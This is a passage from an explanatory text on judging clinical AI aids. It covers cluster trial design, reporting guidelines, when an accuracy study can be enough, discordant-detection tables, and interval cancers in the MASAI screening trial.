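EAGLE had about 189 patients per team. If ρ were 0.01, its 22,641 patients would provide as much information as about 7,900 unrelated ones. Adding clusters helps much more than adding patients to existing clusters, because each cluster counts for at most 1/ρ patients, or 100 in this example. A trial with four hospitals as its clusters therefore provides very little information, however many patients they treat. The Swiss trial of Isabel Pro had only four emergency departments, but each alternated between periods with and without the software, which reduced the problem.

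Randomised trials of AI have their own reporting guideline, CONSORT-AI. It applies to the results, and a companion called SPIRIT-AI applies to the plan.

### When accuracy may be enough

Some new tests do not need a trial that measures patient outcomes. The usual argument, which Lord, Irwig and Simes set out in 2006, is that if a new test finds the same patients as the old one and doctors treat them the same way, earlier trials of the treatment already show how much those patients benefit. The new test then only has to be cheaper, safer or more convenient.

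Suppose a hospital uses one program to flag abnormal ECGs for its cardiologists and wants to switch to a cheaper one. The flags would appear on the same screen, at the same time and for the same staff. Running both programs on the same consecutive patients would probably be enough to decide whether to switch.

Equal accuracy is not quite sufficient, however, because two tests with the same sensitivity can find different people. Suppose that 100 patients have the disease:

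| | New program finds them | New program misses them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program finds them | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Old program misses them | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Both programs have a sensitivity of 80%, but the new one would miss 15 patients whom the old one detects and detect 15 others whom the old one misses. If the newly detected patients have mild disease that would have gone away without treatment, the switch does harm. Researchers should therefore publish this table and describe the patients for whom the programs' results differ.

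In the MASAI trial, software replaced part of the radiologists' reading, and the radiologists found more cancers, some of which might never have caused trouble. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which screening had presumably missed or which had grown quickly. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, so the new method was not clearly worse.

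If an aid finds additional patients, its accuracy can still provide much of the evidence that it benefits patients when doctors know that treatment helps such patients. Effective drugs exist for many people with a weakly pumping heart, so the extra diagnoses in EAGLE probably led to some benefit even though the trial did not measure it. But a trial was needed to show that doctors would order the scan and make the diagnosis.

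Most of the aids in the seven cases do not replace a test. Ada DX and AI Consult add suggestions to a doctor's own judgement, so their effect depends on what the doctor does with them. A chatbot usually replaces a search engine, but the person using it is part of the test. The accuracy of that person's own conclusion is therefore what matters, as in the Oxford study.
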